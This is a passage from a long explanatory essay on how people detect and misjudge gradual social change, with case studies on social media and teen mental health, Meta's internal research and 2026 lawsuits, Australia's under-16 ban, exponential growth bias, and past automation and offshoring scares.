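Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. Suppose that 10% of teenagers are depressed and that social media then worsens everyone's mental health by 0.09 standard deviations. If mental health follows a bell curve, the share who are depressed would rise to about 11.7%, an increase of about a sixth, though few individuals would notice the shift. An effect of that size would matter for public health but would leave most of a large national increase unexplained.

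The researchers do not fall into two clear camps. Orben helped find the tiny association reported in 2019, led the UK research team that called for better experiments, and has joined other researchers in warning against trusting small trials too much. Felton thanks Haidt and Rausch for their comments but does not fully endorse their explanation.

Trials suggest that taking a break from social media improves some young adults' mood, so the evidence is no longer merely correlational. But no study has yet shown how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health since 2012 came from social media, and experiments with adults cannot answer that question.

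### Australia's restriction

Australia has given researchers a much larger intervention to study. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to A$50 million, while children and parents face no penalty.

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the middle of that month, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Despite these removals, the official evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026), found no sudden, nationwide withdrawal from social media. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 for the evaluation before the law took effect and again three to four months afterwards.

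| Share of children or parents | Before | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

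Many children did not have to evade the restriction, since about half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. A separate University of Newcastle study, published in the *BMJ*, also found that about 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. It reported "insufficient evidence of any substantive early effects", according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026).

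These results show that the law had done little to keep children off social media by the southern-hemisphere autumn of 2026, but they cannot yet show whether keeping them off would help. Suppose a child who stops using the platforms gains 0.1 standard deviations of well-being. Because use fell by only 4.4 percentage points, the average for all children would rise by about 0.004 standard deviations. A survey of 803 children could reliably detect only average changes of roughly 0.1 or more, about 25 times larger, assuming each child's two answers correlate at 0.6.

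Early on, the share of children who thought that most children their age used social media fell by 11 points, more than twice the fall in actual use. If children stay on the platforms mainly because they think their peers are there, a change in that belief could come before a change in behaviour. The change in belief could also simply reflect months of news about the ban.

Even with better enforcement, the law will be hard to evaluate because it took effect nationwide on a single day. The restriction may also affect 16-year-olds, the obvious comparison group, because they share schools and friends with 15-year-olds. The first survey took place as one school year was ending and the second after the next had begun, and the school calendar alone could have changed how children spent their time.

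Existing trends also make the ban's effects hard to isolate. Thinkable Review's *The Kids Are All Right Online*, an opinion piece by a critic of the ban, reports that distress among young Australians had been falling since 2022, while their use of social media stayed high. If so, a simple before-and-after comparison could make the law appear to have caused an improvement that began three years earlier. The fall would also be evidence against any theory in which distress simply follows the amount of use, though social media could still be harmful if other improvements outweighed its effect.

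Three months was too short to expect large changes in habits, as Louise Holly, a researcher in Geneva, told Internazionale (*I divieti contro i social media funzionano?*, 2026). The regulator scheduled further surveys for late 2026 and late 2027, at the same time of year as the first. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will follow adolescents in four waves.

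Younger children may eventually provide better evidence than the teenagers who had to give up their accounts. If the platforms enforce the age limit, children who were eight or nine in December 2025, and most of their friends, could reach 16 without having had an account. Researchers could then study the effect of not joining across whole schools and over several years, which none of the trials has measured.

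## What social media companies knew and outsiders could not see

Social media companies could record what each user watched, for how long and at what time of night, and could survey tens of thousands of users whenever they liked. Academics worked with small trials and teenagers' own estimates of how much time they spent on the platforms. When a company holds the evidence of a change, a few employees can study it for years before the people who would have to act learn that the evidence exists.

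Meta, which called itself Facebook until October 2021, is the best-documented example because a leak and several lawsuits exposed its internal research.

### Internal findings and public statements

Most of the events in the table come from the Hindustan Times article *Meta, YouTube negligence*, which relies largely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The 2023 chat comes from the Los Angeles Times article *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media*.

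| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Researchers write in a slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" | Employees |
| March 2020 | Researchers report that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies | Employees |
| March 2021 | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, asked in Congress whether the company has studied Instagram's effects on children, says he believes it has | The public |
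| May 2021 | Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, says research suggests that its effects on teenagers' mental health are "quite small" | The public |
| September 2021 | The *Wall Street Journal* publishes research leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee | The public |
| October 2021 | Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, emails Zuckerberg survey data on harmful experiences | A few executives |
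| July 2023 | A design director complains in a chat that lawyers removed figures on harm from a presentation | A few employees |
| 2026 | Juries see internal documents | The public |

Zuckerberg answered Congress accurately but did not say what the research had found. Mosseri's statement is harder to judge. Large academic surveys had also found weak average associations, and an average effect can be small even if a substantial minority of girls feel worse. But nobody outside the company could check his summary against the slides.

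The 2023 chat makes it harder to say simply that "Meta knew". In it, Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote that children were more than twice as likely as adults to be shown dangerous content and to be bullied. He complained that lawyers had cut such figures from a presentation to senior executives because the executives might later have to testify about them. If he was right, fear of lawsuits kept the evidence from the people running the company as well as from the public. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge in the states' case against Meta also raised concerns about how the company was handling lawyer-client confidentiality.

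The same fear can discourage companies from doing research at all, because studying the harm they may be doing creates documents that can be leaked or used against them in court. Lawsuits that rely on internal research may therefore lead companies to do less of it, unless a law or a regulator requires it.

### What the leaked research could show

Meta's researchers used focus groups, diaries and large questionnaires. In one survey of more than 50,000 people in ten countries, 48% of the teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram. Such studies record what users believe the app does to them, not how they would have felt without it. A girl may blame Instagram for a feeling she would have had anyway, or fail to notice a real effect.

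The percentages are also easy to misread because they cover only teenagers who reported a particular problem. If 40% of teenage girls felt bad about their bodies, and 32% of those said Instagram made it worse, that would be about 13% of all teenage girls, well short of the "one in three" in the 2019 slide. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of those in Britain and 6% of those in America traced them to Instagram.

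Facebook replied to the leak that, on 11 of the 12 problems covered by one of the slides, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. The exception was body image. This is a fair objection to quoting only the worst figure, but it relies on the same kind of self-diagnosis as the figures Facebook was responding to.

In a later project called MYST, Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found that time limits, supervision and other common parental controls had little measurable effect on compulsive use. Children who had been bullied or had unstable families were especially vulnerable. Meta never published the results, which would have helped parents decide whether to rely on such controls.

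Lawyers for the plaintiffs also select the most damaging documents from a very large archive to show a jury, and some of these are only opinions. One employee said Instagram was "like a drug", which shows that someone inside the company was worried but does not measure harm. The surveys are better evidence and gave outsiders good reason to investigate further, but they did not settle how much social media harms adolescents on average.

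### How a metric can leave out harm

Meta also published figures on harmful content, chiefly a measure it calls prevalence:

*Prevalence = views of content that breaks the company's rules / all views*

Prevalence is useful because it gives more weight to a post that a million people see than to one that nobody sees, and because it lets Meta track how well it enforces its rules. But a parent usually wants to know how many children have had a bad experience, and prevalence cannot show that.

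Suppose 1,000 teenagers each see 300 posts a day, which makes 2.1 million views in a week. If prevalence is 0.05%, 1,050 of those views are of posts that break the rules. The number of teenagers affected depends on how those 1,050 views are distributed among them.

| | Spread at random | Concentrated on 50 teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Teenagers who see at least one such post in the week | About 65% | 5% |
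| Such posts seen by each affected teenager | 1.6 on average | 21 |

The same published figure can describe a school where most pupils occasionally see a nasty post and a school where a few pupils see one three times a day. The second school is more worrying if an algorithm keeps sending such posts to children who are already vulnerable.

Prevalence also leaves out anything that upsets people without breaking the rules. In August 2026, Béjar, who later worked for Instagram as a consultant, gave the Oakland jury the example of a video of someone falling that cuts off at the last frame. Viewers find it violent and distressing, but it doesn't break the rules. A company can also lower prevalence by narrowing its rules, without changing what children see.

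Béjar testified that Zuckerberg answered questions about harm by citing prevalence, and that the harm was "100 to 400 times" what prevalence accounted for. Much of such a gap can come from counting people instead of views, so it does not mean that Meta hid 99% of the rule-breaking on its platforms. In the example, 5% of teenagers is 100 times 0.05% of views, even though the metric has missed no rule-breaking content. Béjar had earlier told the Senate that one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on the app in the previous seven days, a share 250 times the 0.05% in the example.

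The size of his multiple is therefore a poor measure of how much was concealed, but his complaint is still valid. Someone who hears "0.05%" in answer to a question about harm to children will probably think very few are affected, even though more than half could be.

Surveys of users' experiences have weaknesses too. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and they may be upset by posts that no company should remove, such as a photograph of a party they missed. Béjar also said that Meta removed only 2% of the posts that users reported as harmful. This could mean that Meta enforced its rules badly or that most of the reported posts did not break them.

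Meta responded to Béjar's 2023 Senate testimony by saying that surveys of users' perceptions were one part of its safety work and had led to new features, such as warnings about hurtful comments. It denies the states' allegations that it hid risks from the public, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). But if Meta was using the surveys to design its products, it could have published the results alongside its prevalence figures.

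### What the courts decided in 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms. Kaley, the 20-year-old plaintiff, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. The jury awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70% of it, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies had said they would appeal.

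The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of children on its platforms. A judge later added $567 million for teenagers' mental health.

The largest settlement came on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland over a lawsuit by 29 states. Reports of its size differ because they include different parts of the deal. Mekelburg gives the breakdown in *Meta's $18 billion social media settlement*.

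| Part of the deal | Maximum amount |
|---|---|
| Claims about young users, from 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories | $16.7 billion |
| Older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | $0.46 billion |
| **Total for the multi-state settlement** | **About $17.1 billion** |
| A separate agreement with Texas | $1 billion |
| **Total for both agreements** | **About $18 billion** |

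Meta has committed to pay only about $12.7 billion of this, over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube making comparable payments to the states, and on those two companies and Snap adopting similar protections for teenagers.

Meta must also change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing them how many likes a post has received. Only a parent can lift the time limit and the night block. Project MYST gives some reason to doubt that such controls will reduce compulsive use. But parents may turn controls on because their child already has a problem, which would make the controls look useless in a survey. Limits that apply to everyone by default could also work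 differently.

Several cases followed, and others remain open:

- **New Mexico's privacy case.** On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over misleading statements about user data and hate speech. Meta says it will win on appeal.
- **The second Los Angeles trial.** Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs in October, according to Geo News (2026). Snap then settled too, which ended the trial during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.
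- **Cases still to come.** Florida rejected the August settlement and plans to go to trial. About 1,200 school districts still had cases pending in late August, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States*.

None of these outcomes is a scientific finding about the effects of social media. The Los Angeles jury decided the case of one woman, whose medical records also described abuse at home. It considered whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, and a substantial factor can be one of several. The jurors were not unanimous, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. A jury also has to give an answer when the trial ends, even if researchers might say they don't know yet.

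A settlement establishes even less about cause and effect. By its own terms, the court's judgment in the states' case is not an admission and sets no standard of care, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*. Each side also had reasons to settle that had little to do with the science. Meta avoided more damaging testimony, and one lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that the states would have found it very difficult to win the same terms at trial and keep them on appeal.

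The $25 billion penalty is the clearest example of a sum that does not measure harm. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) explains that the jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading, and counted more than 43 million violations based on the size of each statement's audience. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the judge could have justified more than $219 billion. Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican heard the statements or was harmed by them, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. That may not matter in a consumer-protection case, but it matters to anyone using the verdict as evidence about social media.

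The trials contributed more by making documents public than through the sums awarded. But juries did not see the research until about seven years after the 2019 slide.

### What outside researchers could check

Outsiders had suspected harm well before the leak. Christian Sandvig, who studies the ethics of information technology, points out in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) that Facebook introduced the "like" button in 2009, and that academics, including him, were warning about its effects on adolescents by 2013. They could not check their warnings against Facebook's own data. Sandvig also says there is now a consensus that the platforms cause harm, though some psychologists who study the question would dispute that.

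Until about 2018, researchers could collect a lot of data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software request information from a platform. A personality quiz used the same kind of access to harvest data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles, and that data ended up with Cambridge Analytica. Newspapers exposed this in March 2018, and Facebook restricted its APIs within weeks. The change protected users' privacy, but it also cut off many legitimate studies.

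That April, Facebook offered instead to supply data through Social Science One, an organisation that Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford had founded to select research projects. The main dataset, about the web links that people shared, did not arrive in full until February 2020. Much of the delay came from efforts to protect privacy. Facebook added random errors to the counts so that nobody could identify a particular user. An error of about 10 hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 5 useless, so such data are better for studying whole countries than small groups.

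In 2021 an Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, noticed that the dataset did not match other figures Facebook had published. The company admitted that it had left about half of its American users out of the dataset. Like Greenspan with the productivity figures, Giglietto found the error by comparing two sources that should have agreed. Researchers who had only the dataset would have had no reason to doubt it.

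Access then narrowed again. In 2023 Twitter, soon renamed X, ended the free access that many academics had relied on. On 14 August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers see which public posts attracted the most attention. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some better data, including how often people viewed a post. But researchers must apply to use it, and Meta limited it mainly to academics and non-profit organisations, so most newsrooms lost access.

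In each of these cases, the company under study decided what researchers could see. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, makes access a legal duty for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 creates two routes:

- **Public data.** Platforms must let qualifying researchers collect information that anyone can already see, such as public posts.
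- **Internal data.** Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and are studying a serious risk to society, such as harm to minors. If it approves, it asks the platform for the data. The platform may object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

The route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, more than seven years after Facebook restricted its interfaces.

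On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, used misleading blue checkmarks and kept an inadequate archive of advertisements. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce researchers' access to public data, but the case did not test whether a regulator can obtain internal data from a company that resists.

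In the United States, the August settlement gives an independent auditor wide access to information at Meta and requires public summaries of the auditor's reports. The auditor will examine whether the new protections work as promised, which is a narrower task than studying how the platforms affect teenagers. But the audit would let someone outside the company notice if another published metric left out most of what users experience.

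### What platform data leave out

Even complete access to platform data would not show what happens to users offline. Instagram's records may show that a girl watched forty videos after midnight, but not whether she slept badly, fell behind at school or quarrelled with her parents the next day. To study those effects, researchers have to combine platform data with surveys, school results or medical records, which requires consent and raises new privacy problems.

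A company's records also cover only its own app. If teenagers switch from Instagram to TikTok because of a two-hour limit, Meta's data will show a large fall in use, even though the teenagers may be spending as much time on their phones as before. People without accounts do not appear in the records, even if being left out of the app harms them.

These gaps limited Meta's own researchers too. They knew far more than outsiders about what teenagers watched and how teenagers said it made them feel, and the company could have run experiments that no university could match. But the researchers had no record of a generation growing up without social media, so they could not have looked up how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health the platforms had caused.

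## How people get used to change, and how it gets a name

Company records lack a comparison with life before a technology, and people's memories are an unreliable substitute because their sense of what is normal shifts with their circumstances. Some of the best measurements of this shift come from research on the weather.

### Normal weather is recent weather

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied what people compare today's temperature with. They counted the posts containing words about the weather among 2.18 billion that Twitter users in the mainland United States published between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared this count with how far the temperature differed from its 1981–1990 average for that time of year. Temperatures had changed unevenly across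 the country, so some counties had already had years of unusual weather in a given season while others had not.

People posted more about the weather when a cold season was colder than usual, but the effect faded with repetition. After about five years of such weather, a week 3 °C colder than the old average no longer drew extra comment. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the period two to four years back counting most. This estimate comes from cold weather. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, but the data were less precise.

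The researchers tested whether people stop mentioning the weather because they have adapted to it, for instance by buying warmer coats. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather was still affecting people's mood after they had stopped remarking on it.

A moving baseline can hide a steady change indefinitely. If the temperature rises by 0.03 °C a year and people compare each year with the one five years before, the weather will always seem 0.15 °C warmer than normal, even after fifty years, when it has warmed by 1.5 °C. Moore and colleagues applied their own estimate to climate projections that assume high emissions, and found that Americans would still think the weather cooler than they expected in about a quarter of the years this century.

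The same window may not apply to technology. Temperatures fluctuate from week to week, which makes a trend hard to remember, whereas many people can recall buying their first smartphone. The researchers also warn that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and other acute events than to changes in average temperature, and a factory closure may be more like an acute event. People also often adapt to a technology, so they may stop talking about it because the problems it caused have gone. As with the weather, researchers would have to check whether the effects have faded along with the comments.

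### A lake that stops freezing

People who overlook a gradual change in one record may see it more easily in another. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, showed 766 people in the United States a graph about a fictional town with cold winters. About half saw the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw only whether the local lake had frozen over each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends over time.

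In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), people who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, while those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The gap was similar with records from five real lakes, at 7.76 against 6.71.

Another of the experiments suggests why. Both kinds of graph showed gradual change, but 73% of people shown a lake's freezing record said they saw a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures. People who saw a shift also tended to rate the effect of climate change higher. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that a viewer can mistake a slow rise for ordinary variation, whereas a lake that used to freeze most winters and now seldom does seems to have changed all at once.

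People therefore notice the lake record partly because it misleads them about how quickly the change happened. It may also affect them more because a lake that no longer freezes means no skating. To test this, the researchers relabelled the same yes-or-no data "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F". The more emotive lake labels explained part of the effect when the trend was unclear, but made little difference when it was clear.

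Participants saw the whole record in a study lasting about two minutes, so the experiments cannot show whether people living through those years would have noticed the change sooner. Economic change can also be recorded as yes or no. A town either has a furniture factory or it does not, and the committee that dates American recessions uses several fluctuating series to decide whether the economy was in one. Such records make a change hard to ignore, but knowing when a factory closed is little help in working out when its decline began.

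### When a small share keeps doubling

People also underestimate growth that builds on itself. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed American students a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer was about 22,000.

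Most people guess far too low on such tasks. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, they typically behave as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size. Even at a fifth, a student would multiply by only about 1.22 each year and guess about 400. The paper also found that seeing more of the series does not help. People do considerably better when the numbers fall instead of rise, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*.

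In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) used the pandemic as an example, asking people how many infections there would be after 30 days, starting from about 1,000. When people were told that cases were growing by 26% a day, their median guess was 15,000, although the correct answer was almost a million. When they were told that cases were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same growth rate, their median guess rose to 256,000, still far too low.

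Knowing about the bias does not remove it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of people estimating case numbers expected others to guess too low, yet they showed the same bias themselves. The error can also affect which measures people support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people supported distancing more once their belief that the virus spread at a steady pace was corrected.

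Suppose a new technology does 0.1% of some kind of work, and its share doubles every four months. After *t* months the share is:

*Share = 0.1% × 2^(t/4)*

The share passes 1% after about 13 months, 10% after 27 and 50% after 36. Throughout the first year, the technology does less than 1% of the work, and a sceptic could truthfully call it negligible. After two years its share is 6.4%, up 5.6 percentage points from a year earlier. Someone who expected the same gain in the third year would predict 12%, but the share reaches 51%.

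Economists made a milder version of this mistake in the early 1990s, when they judged the effects of trade with developing countries just before that trade began to grow quickly.

### Most growth slows down

Extending the curve is not a safe correction. In the example, the technology would do more than 100% of the work after 40 months, which is impossible. Schonger and Sele note that most or all exponential growth hits some limit, so an S-shaped, or logistic, curve may be better for long forecasts. This curve rises almost exponentially at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling.

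The table compares unbroken doubling with two logistic curves that start at the same share and at almost the same rate of growth.

| Months | Unbroken doubling | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 6.4% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 36 | 51% | 34% | 8.4% |
| 48 | Impossible | 80% | 9.8% |

After a year, the three curves are too close for an ordinary survey to distinguish, although in one the technology ends up doing most of the work and in another it never does more than a tenth. To choose between them, an observer has to ask what might stop the growth, such as high costs or tasks the technology cannot do.

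Electricity shows how extrapolation can go wrong even for a technology that did transform the economy. Its share of American factory power more than doubled between 1899 and 1904, to about 11%. At that rate, factories would have been fully electric by about 1918, but they were only about half electric by then. Dismissing electricity in 1904 because its share was small would have been the larger mistake, but manufacturers who scrapped a good steam plant because they expected that growth to continue could also have lost a lot of money.

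### A revolution without a name

People may see the individual effects of a change and still have no name for the change as a whole. *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* (Coleman, 1989) traces how the industrial revolution got its name, which few English writers used until about a century after the change began.

French writers of the 1820s and 1830s were the first to use the term "industrial revolution". Most used it to do little more than compare the new spinning machines or steam engines to France's political revolutions. In 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England, and two years later the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter to it.

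Friedrich Engels was the first to use the term "industrial revolution" repeatedly for a single event of great historical importance. He came to Manchester in 1842, aged 22, to work for his father's firm. In articles published in 1844 and in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), he argued that it had created a new class of wage workers and mattered as much to England as the political revolution had to France. But he wrote in German, and the book did not appear in English until 1887.

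English economists used the phrase "industrial revolution" only in passing. In 1848 John Stuart Mill wrote that opening up foreign trade sometimes works "a complete industrial revolution", then softened this in later editions to "a sort of industrial revolution". Arnold Toynbee established the term in English with his 1881–1882 Oxford lectures on the subject, which were published as a book in 1884, after his death.

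Coleman suggests that the words "industrial" and "revolution" did not fit together easily in English. "Revolution" reminded readers of the violence in France, but new machinery did not threaten the government. "Industry" usually meant hard work, and people said "manufactures" or "trade" for what we now call industry.

### What people saw without the term

People noticed what was happening even without a term for it. According to The Open University, the Manchester doctor Thomas Percival was pressing for local reform of factory conditions in 1796, and Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802. In 1833 Peter Gaskell, whose work Engels later drew on heavily, described how steam-driven machinery had transformed the "moral and social condition" of half the nation. Two years later Edward Baines compared the textile inventions' effect on manufacturing to printing's effect on literature.

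The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited everyone, including workers, because it made goods cheaper and any capital it freed would employ people elsewhere. In the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821), he added a chapter explaining why this could be wrong.

Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £13,000 pays for a year's labour. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine. Afterwards he still has £20,000 in capital and can make his usual £2,000 profit, but more of the capital is tied up in machinery. Only £5,500 remains for wages, so many of his workers lose their jobs. Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was not mere prejudice.

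He did not want governments to discourage machinery. He thought that in practice firms introduced it gradually and usually paid for it from new savings, which would soften the harm. He argued from a hypothetical case, which showed that machines could hurt workers as a class but not whether they were doing so.

The economic historian Robert Allen later estimated that British output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the profit rate doubled. He called this period "Engels' pause" because it matches much of what Engels described. The wage figures are reconstructions, and some other historians find that pay began to rise earlier. In Allen's account, wages began to catch up around the middle of the century, so the pause was ending about when Engels published his book.

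Contemporaries therefore noticed many parts of the change, but few put them together. The lack of a term was probably not the main reason, since Gaskell connected steam power with social change without using it, and Parliament regulated factories decades before Toynbee's lectures. But nobody in 1830 had reliable figures for national output or average real wages. Although Ricardo could explain how workers might lose while their employers did not, he could not have calculated that output per worker was rising much faster than pay.

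A name can also distort the evidence it brings together. Engels and Toynbee both described the industrial revolution as a sudden break with an older, rural England. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, reports that critics find the term either too vague to be useful or misleading, because it implies abrupt change when early growth was slower than historians had supposed. Steam, for instance, added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. Engels also made the industrial revolution part of his case that England was heading for a workers' revolution, which never came.

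## Predicted upheavals that did not happen

Most of the cases so far concern changes that people recognised too late, but people have also predicted upheavals that never came, as Engels did. Since the 1960s Americans have heard that machines would end mass employment, that tens of millions of office jobs could go abroad, and that computers could take over nearly half of all work. These warnings usually went wrong when people treated what could happen to a job as a forecast of what would happen.

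### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon let industry produce almost without limit while employing fewer and fewer people. They expected that wages would no longer support most families, so they asked the government to guarantee everyone an income.

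The fear was reasonable at the time, because unemployment had averaged more than 5% every year since 1958. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Congress held hearings, the bureau conducted a series of studies, and a presidential commission produced a multivolume report.

In its 1966 report, the commission accepted that machines eliminated particular jobs, but concluded that total employment depended mainly on how fast demand for goods and services grew. If output per hour grows by 3% a year and the workforce by 1.5%, with working hours unchanged, output must grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady. If demand grows by only 3.5%, unemployment will rise by about one percentage point a year. People may then blame the machines, although faster growth in demand would create enough jobs.

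Growth did pick up, unemployment fell to 3.5% in the late 1960s, and the subject faded from public debate. The signatories had reasoned that because machines could do individual workers' jobs, the economy would need fewer people. That follows only if the amount of work to be done is fixed, an assumption economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy.

The boom was an imperfect test of their argument. A large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War both raised demand, and employment might not have recovered without them. The machines of the 1960s could also do much less than the signatories expected, so the boom did not settle what would happen to jobs if machines could do nearly everything.

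### Jobs that could move abroad

Alan Blinder, an economist who had doubted that computers were following the path of electricity, warned in 2006 that cheap telecommunications would let employers move office work to countries such as India. He guessed that 42–56 million American jobs, including factory jobs, could be moved abroad.

In *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2009) replaced this guess with a ranking of 817 occupations. He and an assistant read official descriptions of each occupation and asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near the rest of the team, and whether that team had to be in the country.

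| Category | Who belongs in it | Jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | People who can work almost anywhere, such as programmers | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | People whose whole team could move, such as most factory workers | 20.7 million |
| Hard to offshore | People whose team must stay in the country, such as shipping clerks | 8.8 million |
| Non-offshorable | People tied to a particular place, such as nurses | 92.6 million |

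The highly offshorable and offshorable jobs made up 22% of the total. Adding those that were hard to offshore raised the figure to 29%.

Blinder wrote that the number of jobs that actually moved "will surely be much smaller", and that his scores were not probabilities. But he also gave readers reason for alarm. He expected the offshoring of services to become a major phenomenon within decades, and warned that tens of millions more Americans would start to feel insecure in their jobs. Forrester Research, by contrast, had forecast that 3.4 million service jobs would actually move offshore by 2015, or about 2.4% of the workforce.

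*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's scores for 414 occupations with about a decade of census survey data. It found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth, but working from home had increased most in the occupations with the highest scores. Employers had used the new technology to let Americans work remotely, a response that Blinder and others had largely overlooked. Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers. The finding about remote work therefore suited his employer, but anyone could check it against the census data.

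The most exposed occupations did slightly worse than the rest. Of 26 that Blinder called highly offshorable, 15 grew and 11 shrank, according to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Together, the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years, while American employment grew. Anthropic describes "healthy" growth in most of the jobs Blinder identified, which is too generous for this group.

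Some people can also lose out even when totals hold steady. Wright (2013) estimated that offshoring between 2001 and 2007 displaced a significant number of American workers but also created jobs, so the net effect was negligible. *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (Oldenski, 2019) reports that most American firms that increase their offshoring also hire more people at home. Less-educated people and those doing routine tasks are nevertheless more likely to lose work or pay.

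Blinder may well have been right about how many jobs could move abroad. His later household survey with Alan Krueger, *Alternative measures of offshorability*, again found that about a quarter of jobs could, but it found no systematic effect on the pay of workers in those jobs or their chance of being laid off. Moving a job abroad is often not worth the trouble. In a survey by the consulting firm A.T. Kearney, 80% of respondents cited cultural and language differences as a problem and 49% cited customer complaints, according to The New York Sun's *A 'Shore' Thing*.

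Blinder was looking ahead "a decade or two", and Ozimek checked his forecast when that period was only partly over. But the large losses that people feared should have begun to show by then.

### The 47% of jobs at risk

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They put 47% of American jobs at high risk. lukasseel's *The Work Ahead* quotes their warning that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

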